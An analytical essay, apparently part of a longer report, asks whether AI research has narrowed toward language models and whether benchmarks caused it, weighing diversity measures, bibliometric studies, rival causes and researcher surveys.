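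The factor studies limit this argument but don't refute it. A single number loses fairly little information about how models compare on those tests when one component explains 79 per cent of the variation, but it loses most of that information when the component explains only 39 per cent. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's claim is about all possible goals and environments, and no set of benchmarks comes close to covering them.

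They conclude that a bizarre mistake doesn't show that a system lacks general intelligence, just as optical illusions don't show that people lack it. A high IQ test score also doesn't show that a system has broad abilities, because the link between such scores and other skills comes from studies of humans. The same is true of the link between fluent talk and practical skill.

Defenders could use the idea of strange intelligence to explain away every failure. One strange error is a blind spot, but a system that failed at most tasks involving objects would have a narrow intelligence by Chilson and Schwitzgebel's own definition, because it could achieve its goals in fewer environments. Their view mainly changes which gaps matter. A theorem prover doesn't need to see, but a robot that works in people's homes has to cope with stairs, cupboards and cups made for human bodies, so a human profile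 of abilities is a sensible standard for it.

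## Has AI research narrowed, and did benchmarks cause it?

LeCun and Sutton want more research on approaches that don't start from language, and some critics suspect that benchmarks have drawn researchers away from such approaches. Several teams have measured how varied AI research is, though they disagree about when it began to narrow. Hardly anyone has tested whether benchmarks were the cause.

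### Measuring diversity

Suppose researchers publish 1,000 AI papers one year, spread evenly over four topics, and 5,000 some years later, most of them about language.

| Topic | Papers at first | Share | Papers later | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 250 | 25% | 3,500 | 70% |
| Vision | 250 | 25% | 500 | 10% |
| Robotics | 250 | 25% | 500 | 10% |
| Logic | 250 | 25% | 500 | 10% |

The Herfindahl index adds up the squares of the shares. It is 4 × 0.25² = 0.25 when four topics have equal shares, and rises to 0.7² + 3 × 0.1² = 0.52 when one has 70% and the others have 10% each. Dividing 1 by the index gives an effective number of topics, which falls from 4 to 1.9. The Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality, rises from 0 to 0.60, scaled so that 0 means all topics are equal and 1 means a single topic has everything.

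Both measures show a much narrower field, yet the number of robotics papers has doubled. A topic's share of the field matters if topics compete for the same students and reviewers. But Lotfi and colleagues worry that unfashionable ideas will die out, and an idea's survival depends more on how many people still work on it than on their share of a growing field.

Unlike these two measures, the Rao–Stirling index accounts for how different the topics are. It multiplies the shares of each pair of topics by the distance between them and adds up the results. A field split between language and robotics therefore counts as more diverse than one split between language and speech recognition.

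### The topics of AI papers

Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, measured the diversity of AI research using the number of topics, their shares and the distances between them. They took AI papers from the preprint site arXiv up to August 2020 and used a program to sort the words of the abstracts into 557 usable topics. Diversity rose strongly after 2012 by the measures that depend on shares, as researchers tried deep learning on one problem after another, and then stagnated from 2017. A measure that ignores shares and adds up only the distances between topics grew earlier and more smoothly. Diversity declined slightly towards the end in some of their checks with other methods.

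So "narrowing" is a rather strong word for what they found, which is mostly that diversity stopped growing.

In *The AI research space shapes country academic performance*, Zhou, Pan and Ke (2026) sorted 494,311 papers from AI journals and conferences between 1990 and 2021 into 150 topics. They used the Gini coefficient to measure how unevenly the papers were spread across topics each year. The spread became more even until about 2012 and then less even. They describe this as consistent with Klinger and colleagues' result, but the timing conflicts, because Klinger and colleagues saw diversity grow fastest in the years after 2012.

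The difference probably comes more from the papers sampled than from the measures used. Few AI researchers used arXiv in its early years, and 94 per cent of the AI papers Klinger and colleagues analysed date from after 2012. Some of the growth in diversity may therefore have come from new groups of researchers starting to post there. Klinger and colleagues repeated their analysis with 1,000 papers from each year, which controls for the growth in the number of papers but not for changes in who was posting.

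Programs that identify topics from words can also count a renamed topic as a new one. In Zhou and colleagues' data, the multilayer perceptron was the most popular topic of the early 1990s but then lost its lead. It is a forerunner of today's deep networks, so some of its apparent decline may have been the same research continuing under a new name.

Both studies end before ChatGPT's release, but *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers 2015 to 2025, using the full text of about 2.5 million papers in five disciplines. Bekkerman and colleagues measured how much the vocabulary of pairs of papers from the same year overlapped. The average overlap hardly changed in mathematics and physics. In computer science, it rose almost linearly from 2015, slowing slightly after 2021. They attribute this rise to the discipline converging on deep learning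 and generative AI.

This is the clearest sign of convergence, but it concerns computer science as a whole. If AI's share of computer science papers grew from 20 to 40 per cent, the chance that two randomly chosen papers were both about AI would rise from 4 to 16 per cent. Papers would then look more alike on average even if AI research were as varied as ever. Format may also explain some of the similarity. When Bekkerman and colleagues removed 105 stock phrases about things like licences and authors' roles from health and life sciences papers, most of the apparent loss of diversity disappeared. They did not make that correction for computer science, where the share of papers that follow one standard order of seven sections rose from 1 to 19 per cent.

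### A few datasets, and an exception

A field can also narrow in the datasets it tests on. Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, studied 133 groups of researchers, each working on a task such as face recognition or translation. They used Papers With Code, a website that recorded which papers used which datasets, to calculate a Gini coefficient for how unevenly each group's papers were spread across datasets. After allowing for the size and age of each group, they estimated that the coefficient rose by 0.113 between 2015 and 2020.

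By 2020 the median was 0.60, as in the example above. For a task with four datasets, that would mean one of them accounted for 70 per cent of the uses. A rise of 0.113 to that level would mean that dataset's share had grown from about 62 per cent, which is noticeable but not dramatic. More than half of all uses went to datasets from twelve institutions.

Concentration grew more slowly in language research than elsewhere, and in some versions of the analysis it was not clear that it grew at all. Language researchers also relied less on datasets made for other tasks, which accounted for 27 per cent of dataset uses in the typical language task, compared with 72 per cent in computer vision. Koch and colleagues don't know why, but suggest that text may be easier to collect and label. Even so, language papers used some datasets much more than others. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation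 and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022) found that, among datasets with first results in 2018, the top 22 per cent in language had as many papers as all the others together, almost exactly as in vision.

These figures are evidence of narrower testing, but not necessarily of a narrower research agenda, because many groups can try different methods on the same dataset, as Kaggle contestants often do. Koch told AIhub in *The life of a dataset in machine learning research* (2022) that the study measured the risk that overused datasets distort research, not whether they had done so.

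The exception is weak evidence against the claim that benchmarks caused the dominance of language models. If reliance on a few datasets pushes researchers towards a single method, vision should have converged first and language last, but language research soon converged more dramatically than almost any other area. The evidence is weak because a leaderboard that combines many datasets could also push researchers towards a single method, without showing up in a count of datasets.

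### The growth of language model research

Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, counted topics in 80,814 papers from five leading conferences between 2017 and 2025. Until 2022, fewer than 340 papers a year had "language model" among their keywords. The number rose to 944 in 2023 and 3,720 in 2025, and the share of papers with that keyword rose from under 4 per cent to 19 per cent in three years.

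The true share is probably higher, since a paper can depend on a language model without listing it as a keyword. A rough count in PIRA Blog's *What ICLR 2026 Is Really About* (2026) implies that about 2,260 papers at that conference concerned language models or other large general-purpose models. That would be 42 per cent of the 5,355 papers ICLR (2026) reports accepting. The blog used a broader definition, so the two figures don't show that the share doubled in a year. It also classed 1,005 of those papers as work on evaluation or benchmarks, which have themselves become a large research subject.

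Some older lines of work have shrunk in absolute terms. At ACL, the main conference on language research, papers on neural machine translation peaked at 64 in 2019. Work on several other tasks, such as correcting grammar or deciding which sense of a word a writer means, has levelled off or declined. A critic who argues that the research agenda has narrowed needs examples of abandoned research, and could point to these.

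However, translation and grammar correction are poor examples of research that declined because of benchmarks. Researchers had long competed on shared tests of both, and may have moved on because general models made separate systems unnecessary. Methods that never scored well and then lost their last supporters would be better examples, but counts of popular topics inevitably leave those out.

### What else has grown?

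The five conferences accepted more than twice as many papers in 2025 as in 2022. Papers without "language model" among their keywords nearly doubled, from about 8,400 to about 16,100, so research on language models added to other research more than it replaced it.

Reinforcement learning, which Sutton favours, grew from 138 papers in 2017 to 1,202 in 2025, but its share stayed at about 6 per cent. Khanbayov and Kurban suspect that part of the recent growth comes from its use in training language models, which would make it less independent of them than it looks. Diffusion models, which generate images and other data by gradually removing noise, grew from almost nothing before 2021 to 2,101 papers, or 11 per cent. Papers on world models, which LeCun considers essential, rose from 4 in 2023 to 40 in 2025, but that is still only one paper in 500.

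Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* covers about 258,000 AI publications from 2024, far more than the leading conferences accept. A program labelled 46 per cent of them as computer vision, 21 per cent as language and 2 per cent as robotics, and a paper could have several labels. Computer vision is still more than twice as common as language in this wider sample. The robotics figure is probably too low, because the count covers only computer science and many roboticists publish in engineering. The report concludes that research remains concentrated in a few core topics while the range of areas keeps expanding.

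AI has also spread into other sciences. According to the United Nations University, AI-related publications in the natural sciences grew by 26 per cent in 2025 and now make up between 5.8 and 8.8 per cent of research output in those fields.

On balance, AI research has become more concentrated, but its range has not shrunk. If narrowing means that a few approaches make up a larger share of research, there is a good case that it has happened, particularly since 2022. The case that whole lines of research have disappeared is much weaker.

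### AI tools in the natural sciences

People who argue that AI research has narrowed often cite *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, by Hao, Xu, Li and Evans (2026). Lotfi and colleagues mention it right after Klinger and colleagues' study, in a passage about benchmark culture. Hao and colleagues analysed 41 million papers and found that scientists who use AI publish more and are cited more, but together cover a smaller range of topics.

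These scientists are biologists, chemists and others who use AI as a tool. One plausible explanation for the narrowing is that AI works best where data are plentiful, so a biologist who adopts it moves towards questions that already have large datasets. That would harm biology, but it is an effect of AI on other sciences, and we can't infer from it whether leaderboards made AI researchers more alike.

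Lotfi and colleagues also claim more than Klinger and colleagues' study supports. They write that the narrowing "is not incidental to benchmark culture—it is produced by it." Klinger and colleagues studied the influence of companies and did not measure benchmarks. They said that their analysis could not establish cause and effect even for companies.

### Rival explanations

Deep learning could have crowded out other approaches for several reasons, and each should leave somewhat different traces.

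| Possible cause | What we should see if it matters most |
|---|---|
| Benchmarks | Low-scoring methods disappear sooner where one benchmark dominates |
| Hardware | Methods that suit current chips badly decline with or without a benchmark |
| Commercial demand | Research follows what companies can sell, and moves when their products change |
| Cost of large models | University teams leave expensive topics for cheaper ones |
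| Success of one approach | Researchers switch once it works, even in areas with no leaderboard |

Sara Hooker (2020) argues in *The Hardware Lottery* that an idea can win because it suits the available chips and software, rather than because it is better than its rivals. One of her examples is capsule networks, an alternative design for recognising images, which needed operations that ran slowly on chips built for standard networks. Deep learning, by contrast, benefited because graphics processors happened to run its computations quickly.

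Once an approach is ahead, it attracts more tools and users, so its lead can grow even without benchmarks. Klinger and colleagues compare this to how the QWERTY keyboard became standard. They also describe a 2011 model by Acemoglu in which each researcher does best by working on the dominant technology, although everyone would benefit if some kept developing alternatives.

The effects of hardware are hard to separate from those of benchmarks, however. If a method runs slowly on available chips, its developers can train it less in the same time, so it scores lower. The leaderboard would show only the low score, which might persuade people to give up on the method even though the chips were the cause.

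The evidence on commercial demand is mixed. Klinger and colleagues compared equal-sized samples of papers and found that those with a company among the authors covered a narrower range of topics by every measure. Companies concentrated on subjects such as recommendation systems, advertising and faster computation, while academics did more on medical scans, epidemics, and law and ethics. The contrast was less clear between individual organisations. In all 12 regressions that used share-based measures, the estimate pointed towards narrower companies, but it was statistically significant at the 5 per cent level in only three. Some of the narrowest organisations were leading American universities that worked closely with companies, including MIT and Stanford.

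A field can narrow even if none of the organisations in it do. Suppose four laboratories each work on a different topic, and later all four work on both language and vision. Each laboratory has become broader, but the field now covers two topics instead of four.

Companies can also influence research they don't publish. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) cites a finding that 70 per cent of people with new doctorates go straight into industry, which gives students a good reason to learn what companies use. Companies' own papers may matter less than they did. According to Stanford HAI, industry produced 19 of the 100 most cited AI publications of 2022 but only 6 of those from 2024, although companies' share of notable new models kept growing.

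*The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) compared 25 popular research topics and found that those whose abstracts mentioned graphics processors and large-scale computing more often had a smaller share of papers from purely academic teams. Academics moved towards cheaper work and towards studying models that companies had released. The move to cheaper work should make the field more diverse, since universities end up doing what companies don't, but studying released models could make it less diverse if everyone studies the same few. A contributor to *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* thinks universities and companies complement each other, because universities can pursue open-ended questions that would be hard to justify to a manager.

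The simplest explanation for the narrowing is that deep learning worked. Klinger and colleagues admit that some diversity is of little use, for example when researchers keep using an old method out of habit or because they lack the skills to change. If those were the reasons, the field lost little when they switched. But people usually judge success by benchmarks, so this explanation overlaps with the benchmark explanation. A critic has to show that benchmarks led researchers to abandon methods that deserved more support, not only that researchers read the scores.

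### What the timing can tell us

The turn to deep learning after 2012 can't show which of these causes mattered, because they all arrived together. AlexNet won a benchmark, ran on graphics processors, needed a lot of computation, interested large companies and clearly worked.

The turn to language models is more informative. Google's BERT, an early language model, set records on a leading collection of language benchmarks in 2018, and GPT-3 followed in 2020. In Khanbayov and Kurban's count, papers about language models stayed below 340 a year until 2022 and rose steeply only after ChatGPT came out that November. If records were enough to redirect the field, the rise should have come sooner. This suggests that a popular product did more to attract researchers than leaderboards did.

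The evidence isn't conclusive. Many papers that built on BERT described their subject as "pre-training" or named a particular task, so the keyword count probably missed part of an earlier shift. ChatGPT also changed several things at once. It showed that the approach worked, attracted investment, and gave researchers a capable model to study without training one themselves. Khanbayov and Kurban make no claim about causes.

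The contrast between computer science and mathematics or physics is not decisive either. Mathematicians and physicists rarely compete on leaderboards, and their topics stayed as varied as before. But neither field had a single technology that worked so well or sold so widely.

*The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation* describes benchmarks and deep learning as strengthening each other, so it may not make sense to ask how much of the narrowing each one caused. If cheap computation narrows a field only when researchers also compete on scores, removing either one would prevent the whole effect, and no division of the blame would be right.

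### What researchers believed

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed researchers in natural language processing a few months before ChatGPT was released. Nearly nine in ten agreed that the field focused too much on benchmarks, and about seven in ten agreed that it focused too much on scale. Only about one in six thought that scaling up existing methods could solve practically any important problem in the field.

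Survey respondents also guessed how their colleagues would answer. They expected nearly half to believe in scaling, and they greatly overestimated how useful their colleagues thought benchmarks were. This could help explain why a practice survives even though most people dislike it. Researchers who believe that reviewers care about scores will report them, and the reviewers may report scores in their own papers for the same reason. Koch similarly told AIhub that researchers may know of a dataset that suits their problem better but use the famous one because a paper needs it to look legitimate.

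In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published a report by its Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research. The report included a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. About three-quarters of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence.

These surveys are good evidence that researchers are discontented, but poor evidence of harm. People who work on neglected approaches have an obvious reason to think the field neglects them unfairly. Researchers could also misjudge what would work. Within two years of the 2025 survey, systems built on language models were solving famous open problems in mathematics. Developers had by then added a good deal of training on checkable tasks, though, so this wasn't a pure test of scaling.

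### A study that could find the effect

Areas of AI acquired dominant benchmarks at different times, and some never did, so researchers could compare how areas changed with and without one. Suppose the effective number of methods fell from eight to five in the five years after an area gained a dominant benchmark, but from eight to six in similar areas without one. The benchmark would then account for only one of the three methods lost, because the other two would probably have been lost anyway.

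The study should count methods rather than datasets. When a benchmark becomes dominant, reliance on a single dataset rises almost by definition, even if the variety of ideas stays the same. The study should also record how many people still work on each minority method, so that a method with a smaller share of the field isn't mistaken for one that has been abandoned.

Bekkerman and colleagues tested whether language models had changed science by fitting a trend to the years before 2022 and looking for a break from it afterwards. Computer science papers had begun to grow more similar years earlier, so anyone who compared only the averages before and after 2022 would have wrongly blamed language models. A study of benchmarks would also need to check for earlier trends in every area it compared.

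Such a study would also need to account for the rival causes. Comparing areas in the same years, with methods that run on the same chips, would remove much of the effect of hardware. The share of authors from companies could roughly control for commercial demand. The success of a method is the hardest cause to separate from the effect of a benchmark, because people tend to build a benchmark when an area is already becoming popular, often because some method has started to work. The most useful cases would be benchmarks that became dominant without a breakthrough at about the same time.

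A benchmark withdrawn for reasons unrelated to the variety of research on it might provide even better evidence. Koch and colleagues mention two widely used face datasets, MegaFace and MS-Celeb-1M, that were withdrawn by their owners, in the case of MS-Celeb-1M because of a privacy controversy. If face recognition researchers then broadened their methods more than researchers on similar vision tasks did, that would be fairly strong evidence that the benchmark had limited the methods they tried. The comparison would be weaker if many researchers kept using old copies, or if they all moved to the same replacement.

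Even a well-designed comparison of areas with and without a dominant benchmark could miss an influence that reached all of them. If reviewers throughout AI came to expect record scores at about the same time, areas without a dominant benchmark would have narrowed too, and the difference between the two groups would be close to zero. To detect that influence, historians would have to compare AI with other fields that adopted deep learning but judged papers differently.
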